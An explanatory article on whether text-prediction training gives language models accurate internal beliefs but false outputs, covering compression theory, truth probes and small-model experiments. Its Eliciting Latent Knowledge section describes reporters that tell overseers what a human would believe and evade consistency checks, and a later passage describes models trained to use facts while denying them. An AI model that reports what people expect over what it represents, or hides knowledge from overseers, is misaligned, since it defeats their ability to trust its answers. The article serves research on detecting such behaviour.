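# Does learning to predict text give language models true beliefs but untruthful outputs?

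## What does it mean for a text predictor to compress, to know and to be truthful?

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a document and outputs a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Repeatedly picking one piece, appending it and running the program again produces essays, computer code and answers to questions. Developers train the model in two broad stages. They first train it only to predict text, using a very large collection that comes largely from the web. Then they train it to act as an assistant.

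Predicting text well and compressing it into few bits are the same task. This equivalence has suggested that training should push a model towards an accurate internal picture of the world. Text is partly a record of the world, so a model that captures how the world works should need fewer bits to encode the text. But text also contains myths, fiction, sales talk and mistakes, and a good predictor has to reproduce those too. A language model could therefore have accurate internal representations and still produce false sentences.

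### Prediction as compression

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In its example, after the words "The study found that", a model might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and ever smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

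Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. At each position, the training algorithm computes the cross-entropy loss, a number that is large when the model gave the actual token a low probability. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (often billions of numbers) to reduce the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the target is always the next token the author wrote, whether or not the statement it belongs to is true.

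For a single token with probability p, the loss is the logarithm of 1/p. In base 2 it comes out in bits:

code length of a token = log2(1/p)

A token with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits to encode. A token with probability 0.1 takes 3.32 bits, about twenty-two times as many. Probabilities multiply along a document, so code lengths add. The two tokens in a row have a joint probability of 0.09 and take 3.47 bits. Training software usually works with natural logarithms, and dividing its figures by 0.693 converts them to bits.

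This number is called a "code length" because a technique called arithmetic coding can turn the text into a message of about that length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through an example with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the range from 0 to 1. The example model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so encoding "A" narrows the range to between 0 and 0.45. After "A", the letter "I" has probability 0.6, and encoding it narrows the range to between 0.09 and 0.36. Each further letter multiplies the width of the range by that letter's probability. At the end, the coder sends a number from the final range in binary, and a receiver with the same model can repeat the steps to recover the text exactly. Specifying a range of width w takes about log2(1/w) bits. Since w is the product of all the token probabilities, the message length is the sum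 of log2(1/p) over the tokens, where p is each token's probability, to within a bit or two of rounding, and a model with lower loss therefore gives a shorter message.

Delétang and colleagues conclude that ordinary language-model training already has a "maximum-compression objective", and they show that the resulting models work as general-purpose compressors, even on images and sound. Current models compress text very well. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on 7,000 samples from July 2026, recent enough that the models had probably not trained on them. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest, could compress the samples to 6.0% of their raw size on average, or about half a bit per byte (a byte is roughly one English letter). The figure was 3.2% for C++ code and 9.2% for English fiction. These figures leave out the bits needed to store the model itself. Adding those bits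 gives a description length, which the minimum description length principle uses to choose between hypotheses.

### Activations, logits and probes

A language model turns input tokens into output probabilities through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token starts as a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to these numbers, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bank" differ after "river" and after "money". These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers for each token.

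The model multiplies the final list at the last position by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so only the differences between logits matter. If two tokens have nearly all the probability and their logits differ by 2.2, their probabilities are about 0.9 and 0.1.

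The loss depends only on these final probabilities. Training therefore shapes the earlier activations only through their effect on the output, and some of what a middle layer computes may never appear there. Researchers use linear probes to find out what information the activations carry. To probe for truth, a researcher runs true and false statements through the model, records the activations h at a chosen layer, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that were not used in the fitting. If the scores separate these too, w marks a truth direction in the space of activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the model without changing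 it.

A common way to grade the reading is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *LxCIM* (2025) interprets as the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Say a probe gives two true statements the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly and fails only on 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75. Scores unrelated to truth give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", we can use it to compare a probe's scores fairly with the model's output probabilities, even though the two are on different scales.

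A probe by Bürger and colleagues sorted unambiguous statements into true and false with 94% accuracy, using the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) cite this result in *Understanding Large Language Models* and infer that a model can sometimes determine the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. That may well be true, but the probe's accuracy alone doesn't establish it. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it to produce its output.

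A probe's accuracy may also come partly from what the probe itself learns, rather than from what the model has learned. Alain and Bengio found that in an image classifier with random, untrained weights, passing handwritten digits through the layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov reviews controls for this problem. One is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Another is to refit the probe with shuffled labels, which measures how much it can memorise. Altering the activations to see whether the model's output changes is more informative than either control, where it is feasible.

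### Base models and assistants

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever document it is given. After a question, it may write an answer, or more questions if the text looks like an exam paper.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, support this point with an example that doesn't depend on bad data. Good textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern could complete a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. That output is a reasonable prediction of textbook prose, but it would lose the mark on a test.

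Post-training changes what counts as success. In instruction tuning, developers collect requests paired with good responses, format them to mark where each response begins, and compute the loss on the response tokens only. In preference tuning, they supply two responses to the same request and raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The criteria for preferring a response can include truthfulness, along with helpfulness and obedience to the instruction. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program grades the output, for example by running a unit test on the model's code or checking for an exact match with a known answer. These methods reward truth to different degrees. A human judge may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. An exact-match check with a correct answer key rewards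 only right answers, but it works only for questions whose answers somebody already knows.

### Truthful and honest

Everyday speech treats truthfulness and honesty as near-synonyms. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate them by asking what a statement has to match. A truthful system's statements match the world, while an honest system's statements match its own beliefs. A further term, "undeluded", covers the link between beliefs and world. In their notation, for every statement S:

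- truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

A model that is honest and free from delusion is truthful, so a false statement must come from a false belief, a mismatch between belief and statement, or both. *Representation Engineering* (2023) makes the same distinction between capability failures and dishonesty, and notes that tests which only check outputs against the facts cannot distinguish the two.

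The flying object in the diagrams of *Truthful AI* can show how honesty differs from truth. Suppose the object is a plane but the system represents it as a bird. If the system outputs "It's a bird", it is honest but the statement is false. If it outputs "It's a plane", perhaps because its training rewarded that phrase, it is dishonest and the statement is true only by accident.

"Dishonest" here means that the output departs from what the model represents as true, for any reason, including a mechanical one, and does not imply blame. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reserves "lying" for a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is made with the aim of getting the receiver to accept it.

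Researchers differ on how to decide what a language model believes. Evans and colleagues took no firm position, but they expected a good method to identify beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. Ren and colleagues use behaviour alone. They ask the model a neutral factual question three times, with extra indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and count a consistent answer as its belief. If the answers conflict, they record no belief. A truth probe uses the model's internal activations instead, and the two methods can disagree. A model might give the same wrong answer to every neutral question while a probe picks out the right one. The behavioural standard would class that model as honest but mistaken, while by the probe's standard it may have the fact and fail to state it. Much of the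 dispute over what language models "know" depends on which standard one adopts and on whether the probe has passed its controls.

### Two claims to test

The view that compression gives models true beliefs but untruthful outputs combines a representation claim, about beliefs, with a statement claim, about outputs. Either could hold without the other.

The representation claim is that next-token prediction favours accurate internal representations. This is a claim about the pressure training exerts, so a few errors inside a model would not refute it. It would count against the claim if models trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers to the same questions showed no preference for the correct ones, or if prediction improved while the representation of whatever lies behind the text did not. It would also count against the claim if a truth probe did no better on a trained model than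 on an untrained one, or if the probe tracked what people commonly write. What people commonly write is true most of the time, so such a probe would seem to detect knowledge until someone tested it on cases where the two differ. And if editing the supposed representation left the model's predictions unchanged, it would be hard to argue that the model used it for prediction.

The statement claim is that next-token prediction does not favour accurate statements. Evans and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would output the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Imagine a body of text in which seven of every ten passages about broken mirrors continue with the superstition and three with a denial, and treat each continuation as a single token. A model that assigns these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average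 code length of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. A model that assigns 0.9 to the true continuation, the denial, averages 2.37 bits. Training on this text therefore penalises the more truthful model heavily, however accurately it represents mirrors and luck internally.

The statement claim would be weaker if base models' outputs became more truthful as their code length fell, and there is some evidence that they do. Tan and colleagues report a strong association between better compression, especially of technical text, and accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Chan and colleagues call good reasoning in a base model purely incidental to its objective, which looks too strong given that result. Where most of the training text is right, a model that predicts it well will usually also give the right answer. But the association doesn't cover questions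 that most of the training text gets wrong, such as the one about broken mirrors. Better prediction would have to make outputs truer on those questions to overturn the statement claim.

If a base model's output probabilities ranked true answers above false ones as well as a probe on its activations did, that would also count against the combined view, because there would be no gap between what the model represents and what it outputs. This comparison is cleanest on base models, because a post-trained assistant's falsehoods may come from its later training. Until someone rules that out, those falsehoods aren't evidence for or against either claim.

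## Do description-length arguments favour truth?

The minimum description length principle makes the reasoning behind the representation claim precise. It gives each hypothesis M a score,

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | M) is the number needed to encode the data D with its help. The best hypothesis is the one with the lowest total. If a hypothesis is too simple, the data need a long list of corrections. If it just memorises the data, stating it takes about as many bits as the data did.

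When the data are texts in which people contradict one another, the principle favours truth only if the errors are harder to predict than the right answers. Many human errors are at least as easy to predict.

### The cost of two rival theories

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, writes out the code for a corpus of mathematical problems in which each problem appears with an answer from a correct system of rules, T1, and an answer from an alternative system, T2. The total length is

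L(T1) + L(T2) + L(z) + the sum of L(answer | its source) over all answers

The first two terms are the description lengths of the two theories. L(z) is the length of the source assignments, which record which system produced each answer. The last term is the additional length needed to specify the answers once the sources are known. The code must include both theories because it must reproduce the whole corpus, including the wrong answers.

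If right and wrong texts are equally common and nothing in a problem shows which kind will follow, specifying the kind takes one bit either way, so this bit favours neither. The correct rules then determine the correct answer without any more bits. How many more bits the false answers need depends on how people go wrong.

Suppose the corpus has 5,000 problems, and each wrong answer is a random error drawn from 12 possible forms, the average in Krestnikov's main corpus. Nothing in the problem predicts which form will appear, so the code has to specify it, which takes log2(12), or 3.58 bits, per problem and about 17,900 bits in all. Now suppose that every wrong answer follows one coherent false rule, such as Krestnikov's example that a(b + c) equals ab + c. Stating the rule takes a fixed number of bits, perhaps a few hundred, whether the corpus has 5,000 problems or 5 million. Once the code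 includes the rule, the false answers take no more bits to encode than the true ones.

An ideal predictor's probabilities give the same numbers. With random errors, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right answer and 0.5/12, or about 0.042, to each false form. Encoding the right answer takes 1 bit and encoding a false one takes 4.58 bits, a difference of 3.58 bits again. So the right answer is by far the most likely single continuation, even though half of the total probability goes to errors. With one false rule, the right and false answers are equally likely, at 0.5 each.

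The code is therefore shorter for more predictable text. If a true account circulated in twelve wordings and a false one in a single wording, the same arithmetic would favour the false one. Popular misconceptions tend to be uniform. For example, people who repeat the superstition about broken mirrors nearly always say the bad luck lasts seven years, so a model can encode it in very few bits.

In an intermediate case, each problem uses one of ten false rules, chosen at random, and the code needs an extra log2(10) bits per problem, about 16,600 bits over the corpus. But if a visible feature of the problem, such as the last digit of one of its numbers, determines which rule applies, a model that learns the pattern doesn't need those bits. The same would be true of text from several groups of people, each consistently wrong in its own way, as long as the text shows which group is writing.

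Being longer than the true theory doesn't make a false theory less probable in the output, either. The code contains both theories anyway, and, as with the broken mirrors, the best probability for each answer is its frequency in the text.

All this describes an idealised learner, and Krestnikov says it isn't a theorem about how neural networks train. After testing the predictions on trained models, Krestnikov kept only the broad contrast between random errors and a coherent rule, and withdrew the claim that false theories are at a greater disadvantage the longer they are.

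### The Solomonoff prior

A more ambitious version of the argument considers every theory that a computer could run. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to assign a probability to any string x. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, state it as

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

with lengths in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 to the sum and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so strings that a short program can produce get most of the probability. To predict the next symbol, one divides the probability of the extended string by the probability of the string so far.

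Delétang and colleagues describe the same predictor as a weighted average of all the predictors one can write in a chosen programming language, where a predictor with an n-bit program has weight 2^(−n). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that the probability this average gives the data is at least any given predictor's probability multiplied by that predictor's weight, so its code for the data is at most n bits longer than that predictor's. If a 1,000-bit program describes the process behind the data, the average's code is at most 1,000 bits longer than the code based on that program, however much data there is.

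Program lengths depend on the programming language, so this argument doesn't prove that compression leads to the truth. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. The constant doesn't matter with unlimited data, but it can decide the choice between two short theories, because the false rule "ab + c" would be the simpler one in a language with a built-in instruction for it. Sterkenburg contrasts Solomonoff's programme with the usual Bayesian view that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify absolutely, and doubts that the programme provides a foundation for Occam's razor.

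No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by checking the predictor's probabilities at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives at most 0.5. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol, although the sequence follows a simple recipe. Solomonoff's full average is not computable, so a trained network can at best approximate it.

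### Do language models approximate it?

Wan and Mei argue that description-length arguments do favour truth. They use a trained model to compress a string with arithmetic coding. They combine the compressed string, the number of decoding steps and a random seed into a program that reproduces the string and continues it. Every such program belongs to Solomonoff's sum. A lower loss shortens the compressed string, which increases the program's contribution to the sum, so Wan and Mei interpret training as a search for short programs.

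Because the parameters stay fixed after training, Wan and Mei build them into the universal machine and leave them out of the program's length. In effect, they choose a programming language that already contains the model. Delétang and colleagues show how much this can leave out. Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. Including the parameters, at two bytes each, raises the figure to 1,408.9%, while the ordinary compression program gzip compresses the same text to 32.3%. The parameters are a smaller share of the total for training data, which is far larger than a gigabyte. But the loss function doesn't include their length, so any pressure towards simple theories has to come from somewhere else, such as the model's limited capacity or the way the training algorithm searches.

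Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the stronger conclusion. The expected loss equals the entropy of the training distribution plus a term for the model's divergence from it, so the best possible model reproduces the training distribution. Nothing in that objective lists programs or weights them by length. They accept that Wan and Mei's programs contribute to Solomonoff's sum, but point out that the rest of the sum isn't necessarily negligible just because that contribution grows. A later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that the rest is negligible.

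They also used the guarantee described above to test 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They gave the models streams of digits from a fixed class of programs and compared the models' code lengths with those of a very simple code that takes no account of program length. A weighted average that gave the simple code a weight of 0.10 could never have a code length more than log2(10), or 3.32, bits longer than the simple code's. After 24 symbols, the best model's code length was 4.5 bits longer and the median model's was 36.5 bits longer. Over 256 symbols, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three models nearest to the bound, as it would if the simple code had a much smaller weight, but it kept growing for others. Digit streams are unusual input for a text model, so the test counts mainly against the claim of universality. It doesn't show how simple a model's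 theories of ordinary text are. Zenil and colleagues allow that a network could learn to run something like Solomonoff's procedure, but they argue that the training objective doesn't ensure it.

The rival description, a lossy compressor in Shannon's sense, is about what a model discards. An MP3 file omits frequencies that people can't hear. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that training makes activations lossy in a similar way, keeping the information in the input that helps to predict the text that follows. They use a framework called the information bottleneck, which looks for a representation Z of the input X that minimises

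I(X; Z) − β × I(Y; Z)

Here Y is the text to be predicted, I is mutual information (the number of bits one quantity gives about another), and β sets the weight given to predictive information. In OLMo2 7B, an open language model, the activations gained information about the coming text early in training, then gradually lost information about the input that didn't help with prediction. Models below 7 billion parameters struggled to reach this later stage. But the estimates mostly use single tokens as X and Y, so we can learn little from them about whether the compression preserves facts expressed by a paragraph.

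The same model can still be used for lossless compression, because the compressed message supplies whatever the model failed to predict. The loss that Conklin and colleagues measure is in the activations.

The two camps differ less on truth than their dispute suggests, because on either account the thing compressed is text. As Krestnikov puts it, "models compress text, not reality". Human error is one of the causes of text, so even a perfect Solomonoff predictor that read the web would converge on the distribution of web text, including the superstition about mirrors at its actual frequency. A short program for producing such text might well include accurate physics, since the writers live in a physical world, but it would also need an accurate account of human error.

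### Which distinctions are worth keeping

How much of the world does a predictor of text have to represent, then? Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives an exact answer for an idealised model. Assume a finite set of world states W, each of which determines the probabilities of the next token Y in every context C. An encoding sorts the states into cells, and the model must make the same prediction for all states in a cell. The lowest loss that a model can reach with a given encoding is

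H(Y | C, W) + the average Jensen–Shannon divergence within the cells

H(Y | C, W) is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if one knew the context and the exact state of the world. The Jensen–Shannon term measures the extra bits needed when the encoding merges states that call for different predictions, because the model can then do no better than predict the weighted average of those predictions. The term is zero only if the encoding keeps every distinction that affects the next token somewhere in the training text.

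Suppose two states are equally likely, and the next token in some context is either "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other. A model that merges the states has to predict 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1 bit. A model that distinguishes them has an average loss of 0.47 bits, so the distinction saves 0.53 bits each time the context occurs. If the two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the distinction saves only about 0.0003 bits.

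If pressure towards simplicity also penalises each extra distinction by the equivalent of 0.01 bits per prediction, the model should keep the 0.9/0.1 distinction and drop the 0.51/0.49 one, even though the two might be equally important to people. Dalla Riva's theory predicts that, in general, simplicity pressure removes the distinctions that save the fewest bits.

The amount of text also matters. Suppose the context comes up once in a million tokens, so that it occurs a million times in a corpus of a trillion. The 0.9/0.1 distinction then saves 530,000 bits in total, surely more than it takes to write down most facts, while the 0.51/0.49 distinction saves about 290. Under a literal two-part code, including a great many rare facts would therefore shorten the total description of a large corpus. It is much less clear how strongly a real training run penalises an extra distinction.

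This gives the representation claim some support, because a model that reaches the lowest possible loss must distinguish all the states that its training text distinguishes. But Dalla Riva defines states broadly enough to include cultural and informational ones, and for many questions those help prediction most. For example, the next sentence of a passage about broken mirrors depends heavily on whether the writer believes they bring bad luck. Whether they actually do matters for prediction only if it affects what people write, for instance in a sceptic's tally of what happened to people who broke one. If the same text would exist either way, no amount of training on text can separate the two possibilities. And if they lead to different text only in contexts that the corpus never includes, a model can merge them without increasing its loss, and no prompt can then make the frozen model tell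 them apart.

Some truths also have little effect on the next token. Dalla Riva lists mathematical validity, the correctness of code and logical consistency over long stretches of text. Most tokens in a flawed proof are the same as they would be in a sound one. Prediction alone may therefore only weakly reward a model for tracking these kinds of truth, which are the ones people would most like it to track.

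The theorem describes the best possible encoding and doesn't guarantee that training will find that encoding. Dalla Riva checked the formula on small, fully enumerable cases, some of them built from translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, with the languages as the world states. The measured excess matched the Jensen–Shannon term exactly, which confirms the algebra. But languages are unusually easy to tell apart, since almost every word identifies the language it comes from.

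### Translating or simulating a human

Even if a model does represent the relevant states differently, something still has to turn that difference into an answer, and the question of description length arises there too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. A predictor takes some camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. A predictor that gets all the later footage right presumably represents the tampering somewhere. So the developers attach a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". They train it on cases simple enough for people to label.

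At least two different reporters fit those labels. A direct translator finds the variables the predictor uses for the diamond's location and converts them into human terms. A human simulator infers from the predicted footage what a person watching it would conclude. If people label every training case correctly, the two give the same answers on those cases and have the same loss. They differ on the plan that fools the camera, where the translator's answer is "no" and the simulator's is "yes".

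If the labels contain mistakes that people predictably make, the simulator reproduces them and gets a lower loss than the translator. This is another case of the coherent false rule, since a reporter that models the human can encode a systematic human error in few bits. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside and ask whether, with perfect labels, some penalty on the reporter's length or computation would lead training to the translator. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a rough forerunner of their report, worked on one hard case of this problem, taken from an earlier post by Christiano about mismatches between a system's model of the world and ours.

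A penalty on complexity could select either the translator or the simulator, depending on the predictor. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but its length grows as the predictor becomes larger and less like us. The simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world and a method of drawing inferences in it, so its length depends only on the human model. Suppose that model takes a million bits and the questions involve 1,000 concepts. If each concept takes 100 bits to define, the translator needs 100,000 bits and is shorter. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, and each definition takes 10,000 bits, the translator needs 10 million bits and the penalty would select the simulator.

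The simulator is better placed with a language model, because the model has already learned to predict what people write. A reporter could reuse that ability for very few extra bits. Translation may also take few bits, if the model has a truth direction that a reporter can read. Both "this is true" and "people would say this" would then already be variables inside the model, and we can't tell from general arguments about simplicity which is easier to read.

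Penalising computation time gives the translator a better chance than penalising complexity does. The simulator must do human-style inference for every question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But in a predictor with, say, ten trillion variables, even a lookup may require searching a great many of them, and the simulator's inference may be quick if the training questions are easy. Questions that require hard inference, such as decrypting a message, would slow the simulator down, but the translator might not be able to answer them either. Christiano and colleagues consider the time penalty more promising than the complexity penalty, provided that someone can find training questions on which translation saves enough time.

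They also consider penalising a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that relies on it would be penalised. Their counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either "the diamond is safe" or "a human will think so" therefore finishes earlier than an honest one.

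Another idea is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator works with any predictor that outputs footage, whereas a translator is specific to its predictor. For example, a translator might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense in any other predictor. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check needs only a short description whenever the predictor has one, and even a huge predictor can have one. A simulation of physics, for instance, may track vast numbers of atoms with a few laws.

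Comparing answers across cases seems to come closer to distinguishing the two reporters. If two plans are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other, a simulator reports it only in the visible case, and a person might notice the inconsistency. A more elaborate simulator could try to look consistent under every check people can apply, and the effort this takes would depend on the people, not on the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument here as far from watertight.

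A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* answers that a simulator can use the state as a random seed to pick some possible world that fits the footage. Its answers would then vary as required, and simulating would still be simpler and faster than translating. A contest entry, *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human*, changes the architecture so that the predictor can use only the reporter's answers. A simulator that reported the diamond as safe would withhold information the predictor needs, which would raise the prediction loss.

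That design gives accurate answers a value in bits, just as Dalla Riva's Jensen–Shannon term does for distinctions. But the loss rewards answers for the information they carry, and a private code in which "yes" no longer had its usual meaning would carry as much information as plain English. A second weakness is that if human concepts are too coarse for the task, having to express everything in them makes the predictions worse.

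These counterexamples show that neither brevity nor speed favours the translator in general, but they do not show that simulation is likely. Each describes a possible predictor for which a penalty would select the wrong reporter, because the aim was a method that works regardless of how the predictor works internally. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

### Quirky models

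In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a small version of the problem in which they knew all the answers. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which gave 96 models. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name is "Bob". In the addition set, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if the first digit is one too high, so it accepts 25 + 31 = 66 and rejects 56.

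They used linear probes as reporters and trained them only on prompts with Alice. In those prompts the model gives the correct answer, so a probe could learn to track either the truth or the model's output. In prompts with Bob, the two can differ. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a floor, set by a probe that learned Bob's answers, and a ceiling, set by a probe that learned the correct answers in Alice's prompts. In a harder test, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, and the best method recovered 75% of the gap. The average floor in that test was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so the probe reached an AUROC of just under 0.8. Probes on middle layers generalised best from Alice's prompts to Bob's, and those on later layers were less reliable.

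This is encouraging for translation. A very simple reporter, trained on answers that people could check, mostly kept tracking the truth when the model's output did not. The best method recovered 86% of the gap on questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob's answer there depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not", so the model doesn't need the true answer to give Bob's. The method recovered 81% for addition, where a model can't apply Bob's rule without first working out the true sum, but only 40% on a set of science questions.

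The experiment leaves out the conditions that most favour simulation. All the labels for Alice's answers were correct, so predicting human mistakes would not have helped a probe fit them. A linear probe is also too small to contain a model of a person, and can only pick up a variable that the language model already computes. More recent work uses larger reporters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal the model's knowledge, and describes two earlier methods, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train separate decoders to interpret activations. These reporters can answer far more kinds of question than a probe, but they also have much more capacity to learn what a person would say.

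Researchers have also made test cases where they know what the model is concealing. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective ways of extracting the fact needed no access to activations. The researchers wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model continue.

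## Do models trained on contradictory text prefer the correct answer?

An ideal predictor trained on an even mix of correct and wrong answers would reproduce that mix. Real networks learn imperfectly, so they might favor correct answers because one correct rule is easier to learn than many unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov tested for this preference in small models trained from scratch, so earlier training could not have influenced the result. The models showed a small preference for correct answers when the errors were random, mostly in the larger of these models. With one exception, the preference disappeared when the errors followed a single consistent rule.

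### Two solutions to every problem

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct solution might simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, while the wrong one has an error in the last step and ends with 2x + 11. In one version of the corpus the errors are random, and in the other the wrong solutions to all problems of one type follow the same coherent false rule.

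The models use the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in four sizes from 3.5 to 86 million parameters. They are tiny by current standards, and their small size let Krestnikov repeat each condition with several random starting points and control everything the models read.

### Winning every pair without a preference

The obvious test is to show the model a problem and measure how often it gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one. This rate is called pair accuracy, and 50% seems to be chance level.

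If half of the answers in the training text are correct, a model that merely copies the text's frequencies will score at chance when the correct answer is paired with a wrong one, but only if there is one possible wrong answer. Suppose instead that the errors take four equally common forms. The model then gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and each falsehood 0.125. The truth wins every pair, so the model scores perfectly, although it gives half of its probability to errors and has no overall preference for truth over error.

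The revised study therefore lists every false string that the error generator could have produced for a problem, and computes

share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + the sum of p over all the false strings)

When the correct solution is compared with all the possible errors together, a frequency copier gives it 50% of the probability, however many forms the errors take. The 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors gave it 59.0%. Their pair accuracy was 87.4%, and when Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the one error that the corpus contained, it had 77.6% of the probability. These two simpler measures exaggerate the excess over 50% by a factor of three to four.

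The first version of the study, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, relied on pair accuracy, and summaries based on that version repeat claims that no longer stand. For example, the first version reported that the preference for truth persisted when wrong texts outnumbered correct ones four to one, because the correct solution still won 69% of pairs. But the errors in that corpus took about 5.5 forms on average. A model that only copied the frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 20% and each wrong form about 14.5%, so the correct solution would usually win without any preference for truth. Krestnikov no longer counts such results as evidence of a preference.

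### How large the preference is

Besides the main corpus, Krestnikov used a second one in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The results for random errors were as follows.

| Parameters | Main corpus, pairs won by the truth | Main corpus, share of the truth | Second corpus, share of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
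| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

On the main corpus, only the largest models exceed 50%. The smaller models' low shares can reflect incompetence rather than a preference for falsehoods, because a model that can't do the sums spreads its probability over many similar-looking answers, only one of which is correct. As a control for a later experiment, Krestnikov trained models on problems with no false solutions, so the share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. Only a share above 50% is therefore clear evidence of a preference.

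When the false solutions followed a coherent rule, models trained on the main corpus preferred the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the time across all sizes, with 48.8% at 86 million parameters. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, which gave them a small advantage because every extra token lowers a string's probability. Among solutions of equal length the share was 46.7–49.3%, and on the second corpus it was 50.1% for the largest models. The models therefore showed almost no preference between correct solutions and consistently false ones.

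Training produced this preference even though the loss slightly penalizes it. Giving the correct solutions a probability of 59.0% instead of their actual frequency, 50%, adds at least 0.02 bits to the loss per problem on average. Presumably the models learned the correct rules sooner or better than they learned how widely the errors were spread. If so, the preference is a side effect of imperfect learning, and a model that fitted the corpus perfectly would not have it.

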